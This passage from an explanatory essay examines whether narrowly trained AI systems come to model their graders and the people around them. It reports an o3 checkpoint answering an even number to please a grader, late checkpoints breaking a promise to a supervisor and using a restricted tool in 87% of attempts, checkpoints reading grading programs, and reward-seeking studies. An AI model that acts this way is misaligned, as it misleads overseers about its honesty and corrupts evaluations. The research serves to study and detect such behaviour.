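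However, the broad change isn't an inevitable result of the training examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes how researchers avoided broad misalignment by adding a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can limit how far a model's predictions move from those it made before. Without such a penalty, training seems more likely to produce the broad change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They could also use the model's activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers, which again suggests that the broad change depends on what the model already contained.

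In emergent misalignment, the model had already learned about villains before it saw any insecure code, so the finding does not prove that narrow training produces broad and dangerous models. A network trained from random weights on the same 6,000 examples would have no villain characters to strengthen, and it could not answer questions about power at all. The finding is still a serious warning to a company that builds its "medical AI" by fine-tuning a general language model, because the resulting system is broad even though its job is narrow. MIRI's note concerns a different case, a system trained only on medical facts.

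### The grader becomes something to model

After pretraining, developers now routinely train language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a program that tests the model's code or another model that judges its answer. A language model has read about graders and can often see evidence of one, whereas Leela's training target came from a search of the board position and gave the network nothing to learn about an outside judge.

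In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray data from a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intent. To tell them apart, researchers must change the model's beliefs about the grader while keeping everything else the same. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, since a capable model may recognize the test. In one trial, GPT-5.5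 recognized it and followed the user's preference instead of the grader's.

The researchers changed these beliefs by fine-tuning models on thousands of invented news articles, company memos and other documents that describe what a grader rewards. A first version failed because models transferred the preference from one authority to another. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style.

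They solved this by setting two authorities against each other, as they describe in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). One copy of a model reads that the grader *G* prefers a feature *f* of the code while another authority *D*, such as users, prefers its opposite. A second copy reads the reverse. If *R* is the share of outputs that have the feature, the gap is

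*R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers not-*f*) − *R*(*G* prefers not-*f*, *D* prefers *f*).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers started with features with no right answer, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. To test the method, they trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, the gaps were in that authority's favor each time. The AI safety group Redwood Research had separately trained a version of the same model to cheat on tests. That version's grader gap for one feature was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

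They then applied the method to o3 checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Over the run, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the result isn't just a growing tendency to obey whichever authority the documents mention.

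The most striking result comes from a test of honesty, in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't complete its task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

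| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise nearly every time. A developer who tested it only under that condition would have found it more honest than the early checkpoint.

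To behave like this, the model has to apply a general statement about graders to its own work. That is closer to a self-model than anything in the evidence from chess or Sokoban. But the researchers' definition covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid being changed or to gain influence later. Only the second would use its understanding of training strategically, and the experiment doesn't distinguish them. The evidence is also limited to the situations the researchers tested, which were mainly coding tasks.

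The result may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3's training probably differed from o3's in many ways, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning on a language model isn't always enough to measurably increase reward-seeking.

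METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. This behavior is consistent with an interest in the grader, but it is weak evidence about narrow training because the agents came from broadly trained models with access to tools.

### Why varied training may favor attention to the grader

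Reinforcement learning can spread a behavior that nobody chose to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. If the trait is a fixed property of each output, its average level *T* changes by

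Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. Flattering answers are correct 70% of the time and other answers 45% of the time, so half of all answers are correct. If a training step makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong answer 0.8 times as likely, the share of flattering answers rises to 21.6%, even though the grader checked only correctness.

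Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model with half a billion weights. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation closely tracked the change. However, following a suggestion is a simple habit, and the model didn't need to represent the person who made it. The habit also directly helped the model earn reward, unlike the flattery in the example, which only accompanied correct answers.

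The same reasoning applies to ways of thinking. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy model to ask when training favors thinking about reward over task-specific skills that earn reward without such thinking. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which a model thinks about reward, *a* the average reward on those attempts and *b* the average reward on the rest. The toy model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which *p* changes in proportion to

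*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*).

Both approaches also improve with practice. On a single task, thinking about reward can win if it starts with an advantage and the task-specific skill doesn't improve too quickly. If it starts at a disadvantage, it can still win by improving fast enough to catch up early.

Spreading training over more tasks leaves less practice for each task-specific skill. If developers spend 10,000 attempts on one task, a skill specific to that task can benefit from all of them. If they spread the same attempts over 1,000 unrelated tasks, each specific skill gets only ten, while a strategy that works on every task can still benefit from all 10,000. In the toy model's simulations, thinking about reward could therefore start out less likely and still take over when there were more environments. The post's hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to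 emerge.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. These measurements could help test claims about why reward-seeking spreads.

The hypothesis that variety favors reward-seeking depends on the general strategy carrying over from one task to another. The toy model assumes that it carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, and that learning a task in the ordinary way doesn't make thinking about reward more effective. Its author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. One commenter objected that if thinking about reward works only by drawing on the specific skills, a network may perform better if its capacity goes directly to those skills. Many other abilities, such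 as arithmetic, also carry over widely, so variety may strengthen ordinary competence as well as attention to graders.

For narrow training, this is mildly reassuring. A network that practices one task has less need for a strategy that works everywhere. A network that starts from random weights also has no tendency to think about graders, so *p* starts at effectively zero, and the replicator equation keeps it there. But training can create representations that weren't there at the start, as it did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board. The equation describes how an existing way of thinking spreads, so it can't rule out that a new one will form.

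Starting from a pretrained model removes much of this reassurance. The model can already reason about graders, so training on even a single task may strengthen that habit if it increases reward enough. Reducing variety also has a drawback, since the taxi network learned a much better map from random walks than from efficient routes. But the random walks varied the routes within one task, while the hypothesis about reward-seeking concerns many different tasks that all have graders. A developer might be able to vary the data within a task without adding more tasks. Neither the toy model nor the equation shows how much that would help, or what would happen to a network trained from scratch on one task.

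### Which differences from the games matter

Language models differ from the game networks in the breadth of their data, their size, their reinforcement learning and their access to tools. Most comparisons involve several of these differences at once, so comparing a chess network with o3 can't show which factor is responsible.

The o3 checkpoints come closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because they come from one training run and share the same pretraining. Reward-seeking rose as that run went on. The Olmo test compared checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Both models started from broad text, so these comparisons don't show what reinforcement learning would do to a model trained only on narrow data.

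The evidence on breadth of data is less direct. The persona experiments show that narrow fine-tuning draws on features the model already had, and the search through web documents suggests that those features came from villain stories. To confirm this, researchers would have to pretrain a second model without the stories and then fine-tune both models on the same bad advice. Emergent misalignment has appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, but they all learned from broad text, so comparing them can't show what breadth contributes.

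OpenAI's observation that more capable models seem more situationally aware doesn't isolate the effect of size either. Newer models are often larger, but they also tend to be trained on more data and with more reinforcement learning. Karvonen's two chess networks were trained on the same data, but one was only twice as large as the other.

A model with tools for opening files may learn what its grader checks by reading the grading program, without having to infer it from rewards over many attempts. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of samples on some tests. Both early and late checkpoints did this, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because both had access to them.

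A better test of breadth would start with two networks of the same size and design, one with random weights and the other pretrained on broad text. Researchers would train both by reinforcement learning on the same single task, with the same tools and grader, then look for a representation of the grader inside each. This comparison would still be hard to make fair, because the network with random weights would probably need far more practice to reach the same skill, and so would be graded many more times.

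## A proposal to train capable systems without models of humans

Language models learn about people, companies and AI systems from their pretraining text. A developer who wanted a safer system might therefore leave that text out and build a system that is very good at science but knows little about its users. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to take this option seriously. They use "human models" to mean anything a system learns about how people think, act or judge results, including a network that predicts whether people will approve of an answer. Most safety research at the time relied on such models because it aimed to teach AI systems what people want.

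### Why less knowledge of people might be safer

Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and engineers review the design before anyone builds it. If the system has a detailed model of transit but no model of the engineers, a design that impresses them is probably good. If it has also learned to predict their approval, it may produce designs that look better than they are. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second case to preparing for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

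Suppose, for illustration, that half of the system's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good 90% of the time. If the system has learned what reviewers overlook, so that 60% of its bad designs pass, that figure falls to 60%.

Avoiding human models doesn't solve this completely, because engineers who keep adjusting a system until its designs pass review may still end up with one whose mistakes are hard to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when engineers revise the system, whereas a system that models its reviewers can aim at their approval all the time.

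Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. A good model of the operators makes it easier to find a security hole they missed, hide an activity from them or talk them out of an objection, so the two kinds of system may be only a small design change apart. Kumar and Garrabrant think that predicting people, who pursue goals, might also make a system slightly more likely to develop parts that pursue goals of their own.

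In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant said his main reason for avoiding human models had become that it would make systems easier to monitor. With enough work, people might learn to tell whether a network is modeling physics or people. It seemed to him far harder to tell whether a network that models people is doing so to help or manipulate them, so a ban on all human modeling would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

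The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes a concrete version called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal activity to make sure that it represented nothing else. Hubinger doesn't think the restricted data would be enough, because a model that represents only its own problems could still create another model that represents the outside world. He suggests either preventing the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or making sure that any such search is aimed only at the immediate task. He hopes that both would be easier in a model that doesn't represent people.

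Carlsmith's 2021 report instead discusses restricting what a system can do. He argues that an AI skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, could be about as useful for curing cancer and much less dangerous. But he is discussing systems that already plan and have strategic awareness, so he isn't claiming that specialization would prevent either. He also warns that a single specialty can make a system dangerous, such as designing viruses or copying itself onto new computers.

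### Objections and replies

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to remove all information about people from a task. A transit network has to serve passengers, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever wrote them. A network trained on competition mathematics might learn that answers tend to be neat whole numbers, which is a fact about the people who set the problems.

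A system can pick up traces of people from its data without modeling them in detail. Shah suggested treating human modeling as a matter of degree that depends mainly on the system's task. The chess networks fit this view, since a single estimate of skill captured much of what the moves revealed about the player. Developers can also choose data with fewer traces of people. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a virtual environment generated by a program to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human-made text and video.

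Oversight creates a harder problem, because feedback from people contains information about people. The system learns little about its developers if they score only results, and an experiment or a proof checker can verify those results. But safety may also require developers to judge how the system reasons, and it can then learn what they consider good reasoning. During the conversation, Shah came to accept that this matters for a physics system, although it would add little to what a sales system must learn about people anyway.

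A system trained without feedback on its reasoning would have to develop its own ways of reasoning through a process like evolution, and these might be so alien that nobody could follow them. Garrabrant acknowledged this drawback. He argued that the two approaches have different kinds of risk and that researchers should study both, since he wasn't satisfied with either.

The system might also not be very useful. People usually want things they can't fully specify, and a system that knows nothing about people can't fill in what they left out. Carlsmith adds that customers value flexible workers and that a set of specialized systems can be hard to coordinate. He also notes that for tasks with little data, such as designing a good railway system, training a general system first may be the only practical way. Shah thought general reasoning would be so much easier to learn from people than from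 scratch that he would bet against a general scientific AI built without human examples.

Hubinger replies that solving purely scientific problems may be valuable enough. Progress on protein folding or serious diseases could be worth more than anything else advanced AI produces. But a system that must not think about people can't help us work out how to make other AI systems do what people want. It might even make things worse by speeding up technology, including AI, without improving anyone's ability to control it.

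Shah and Garrabrant also discussed what would happen if developers made such a system far more intelligent. Shah thought that a scientific system somewhat smarter than people would probably be safer for not knowing about them, but that a vastly smarter one with its own goals might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this approach forever. The scenario assumes that the system has goals beyond its task, and there is no obvious reason why training on abstract problems would produce them. If a system did have such goals, though, its past ignorance of people would be a weak safeguard.

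Shah still considered the full plan unlikely to work, but favored steering AI toward physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. This more modest version doesn't require building a general intelligence that has never encountered people.

### Scientific models trained on restricted data

When Garrabrant asked whether AI could do excellent scientific work without learning from people, Shah pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and structures that scientists had measured. It clearly represents protein structure, since that is what it outputs, whereas Othello-GPT's representation of the board was an unexpected by-product of training. AlphaFold shows that a system can be extremely capable in one part of science without learning from text about people, but not that the same approach would produce a general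 scientist.

Networks trained on molecules written as text give a closer parallel to the game networks. In a notation called SMILES, a ring of six carbon atoms is C1CCCCC1, where the first 1 opens the ring and the second closes it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a small network on such strings without rewarding it for predicting the closing digits. Where a ring should have closed, the network wrote another atom and gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. After they restored the missing reward, two training updates raised that probability to 0.36.

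The network probably already tracked something close to an open ring, because two updates would hardly be enough to learn this from scratch. But it might have learned only a rough rule, such as closing a ring after a typical number of atoms. Probes and interventions could distinguish these explanations better than output probabilities can.

This test gives no evidence that the network models chemists. But a collection of molecules can contain information about people, because chemists choose which ones to make. A network that predicts the next molecule in a list of known drugs could benefit from learning chemists' preferences.

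### Removing a subject from the training text

Researchers can test the proposal on language models by removing a subject from the training data and measuring what knowledge remains. Finding all the relevant text is difficult. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text related to biological threats that uses a list of terms to flag documents and a small language model to examine them. The second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. But a word list misses text that describes a thing without naming it, as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) notes about a filter for mentions of animals.

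Removing whole documents can also be too imprecise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Rathi and Radford found that models can learn from short medical passages inside documents that are mostly about something else. A developer who filters by document must therefore either leave those passages in or discard a lot of harmless text, so Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead.

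Even if a filter removes every example of a subject, a model may still learn much about it from the remaining data. Marosi and Antal trained chess networks only on games without a check, which is an attack on the king that the player must answer. They then tested the networks on the first check in new games. Among the legal replies, the networks' top choice matched the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for networks trained on ordinary games.

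The networks had also partly learned which replies were legal. The researchers made pairs of positions in which two moves swapped legality, with each legal in only one of the two, so a network had to use the board to get both positions right. The smallest network got both right in 65% of the pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for networks trained on ordinary games. Ordinary positions probably helped, because a king may never move onto an attacked square, whether or not it is in check.

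The missing examples still mattered. In another experiment, a network was given games that contained checks but was never trained to predict the replies. It assigned 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a normally trained network.

Marosi and Antal found that this deficit grew as the network got better at the rest of chess, but that removing it also took less data. When trained on the replies, the most advanced checkpoints reached a fixed level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a new network needed, or between 3% and 7.5% if the steps that restarted training are included. A made-up rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one. Much of the reduction therefore came from related knowledge rather than a general ability to learn quickly.

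Medicine shows a similar pattern. According to Marosi and Antal's summary, Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective in larger models. They also found that fine-tuning restored the missing ability with less than 0.2% as much text as the original training, and that larger models needed a smaller share. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens (roughly a novel's length) of text from PubMed, a database of medical research, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. This suggests that the filter delayed the learning of medicine more than it prevented it, though models that predict medical text equally well may not be equally good at medicine.

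These subjects were closely related to the remaining data. Training on biology helps a model learn medicine, and training on ordinary chess helps it learn about check. Removing a book about persuasion from a general language model's training data would probably be similar, since novels, letters and news reports also show how people influence each other. Training a network only on molecules doesn't similarly help it learn about people.

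Developers can also filter discussion of AI out of a model's training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained with and without ordinary discussion of AI systems, and the filtered models showed less misaligned behavior. Adding invented examples of AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the training text, improved behavior much more. Those examples work by giving the model a better picture of AI, so the result doesn't support the idea that keeping the model ignorant is the most effective approach. The filtered models' better behavior also doesn't show that they had no concept of an AI system.

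### Models that stop at a date

A cut-off date for training data removes many subjects at once. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931. To test whether it could learn a skill that didn't exist then, they put several short Python programs in the prompt and asked for a new one. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

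The model had 100 attempts at each problem, and all its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. Still, performance improved slowly with model size. The model had apparently learned enough about patterns and opposites from the old text to use the information in the prompt, even though it had not learned about computers from that text. A model can therefore start to work with an unfamiliar subject without any change to its weights.

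Particular events are much harder to work out from earlier text. Short descriptions of events were more surprising to the model if the events happened after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s. The theory of prediction would lead one to expect this, because most details of later events leave no trace in earlier documents. However, rising surprise is weak evidence that a cut-off worked. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which builds a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off of 1840, shows that surprise also rose after 1840 for a model trained on a collection that included the test history.

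In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked several historical models about events. Levine and colleagues' model, after training for conversation, gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of events before its cut-off and for almost none after it. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, it showed knowledge of 0.9% of the later events. Luo and colleagues' own model did similarly on later events, but that result is less informative because the model could correctly recall only about 6% of the earlier ones, so it would probably have recalled few later events even if its training data had included them.

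The few failures mostly look like leaks. Luo and colleagues' model had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to journals and other serials that a library had dated by their first volume, so later volumes passed the filter. Levine and colleagues report that their model had picked up some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, despite a classifier they had built to remove modern text. A model is very unlikely to have deduced the United Nations from documents of the 1920s, so these leaks are easy to recognize. Leaks about people in a medical dataset would be much harder to spot, because nobody knows exactly what a capable model could infer from the legitimate records.

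### What a developer would have to check

Before relying on a system's narrowness, a developer would have to find out what its data reveal about people. One test is to train two predictors on the same patient records and give one of them extra information, such as which doctor made each decision. If that predictor does better, the doctor's identity affects the data, and a network could improve its predictions by inferring it. If the two do equally well, inferring it would probably help little, at least for predictors of that size.

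Testing the data can't replace testing the trained model, and a poor score on questions about people isn't enough either, as the taxi network showed. In Marosi and Antal's experiments, when models scored near the bottom on a missing skill, their scores were almost useless for predicting which would learn it faster, ordering only 53% of pairs of runs correctly. A measure based on how well a similar model would have done with the missing data ordered 85% of pairs correctly. A developer could therefore train a copy of the system on a small amount of text about people, measure how fast it learns, and also probe for what it already represents.

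The developer should examine the source of the reward just as carefully, because a system can learn more about people from a panel of reviewers than from a laboratory measurement. The developer should also check for unintended effects on the score. For example, if a run loses points whenever an operator pauses it, even a chemistry system could learn to avoid interruptions.

Starting narrow training from random weights avoids the knowledge about people that a pretrained language model brings, but a general model can still influence the training if it writes the examples or grades the answers. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge their historical model's replies during its conversational training. After this training, an earlier version of the model wrote in the numbered-list style of modern websites.

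Finally, a system can stop being narrow after its developers finish training it. A chemistry model that reads research papers will encounter their authors' arguments and ambitions, and one that uses a general language model can draw on that model's knowledge of people. Carlsmith points out that a well-coordinated group of specialized systems may act like a single general agent. Testing each part separately could miss this, so the developers would have to test the parts together and retest them whenever someone adds a tool, a data source or a more capable model.
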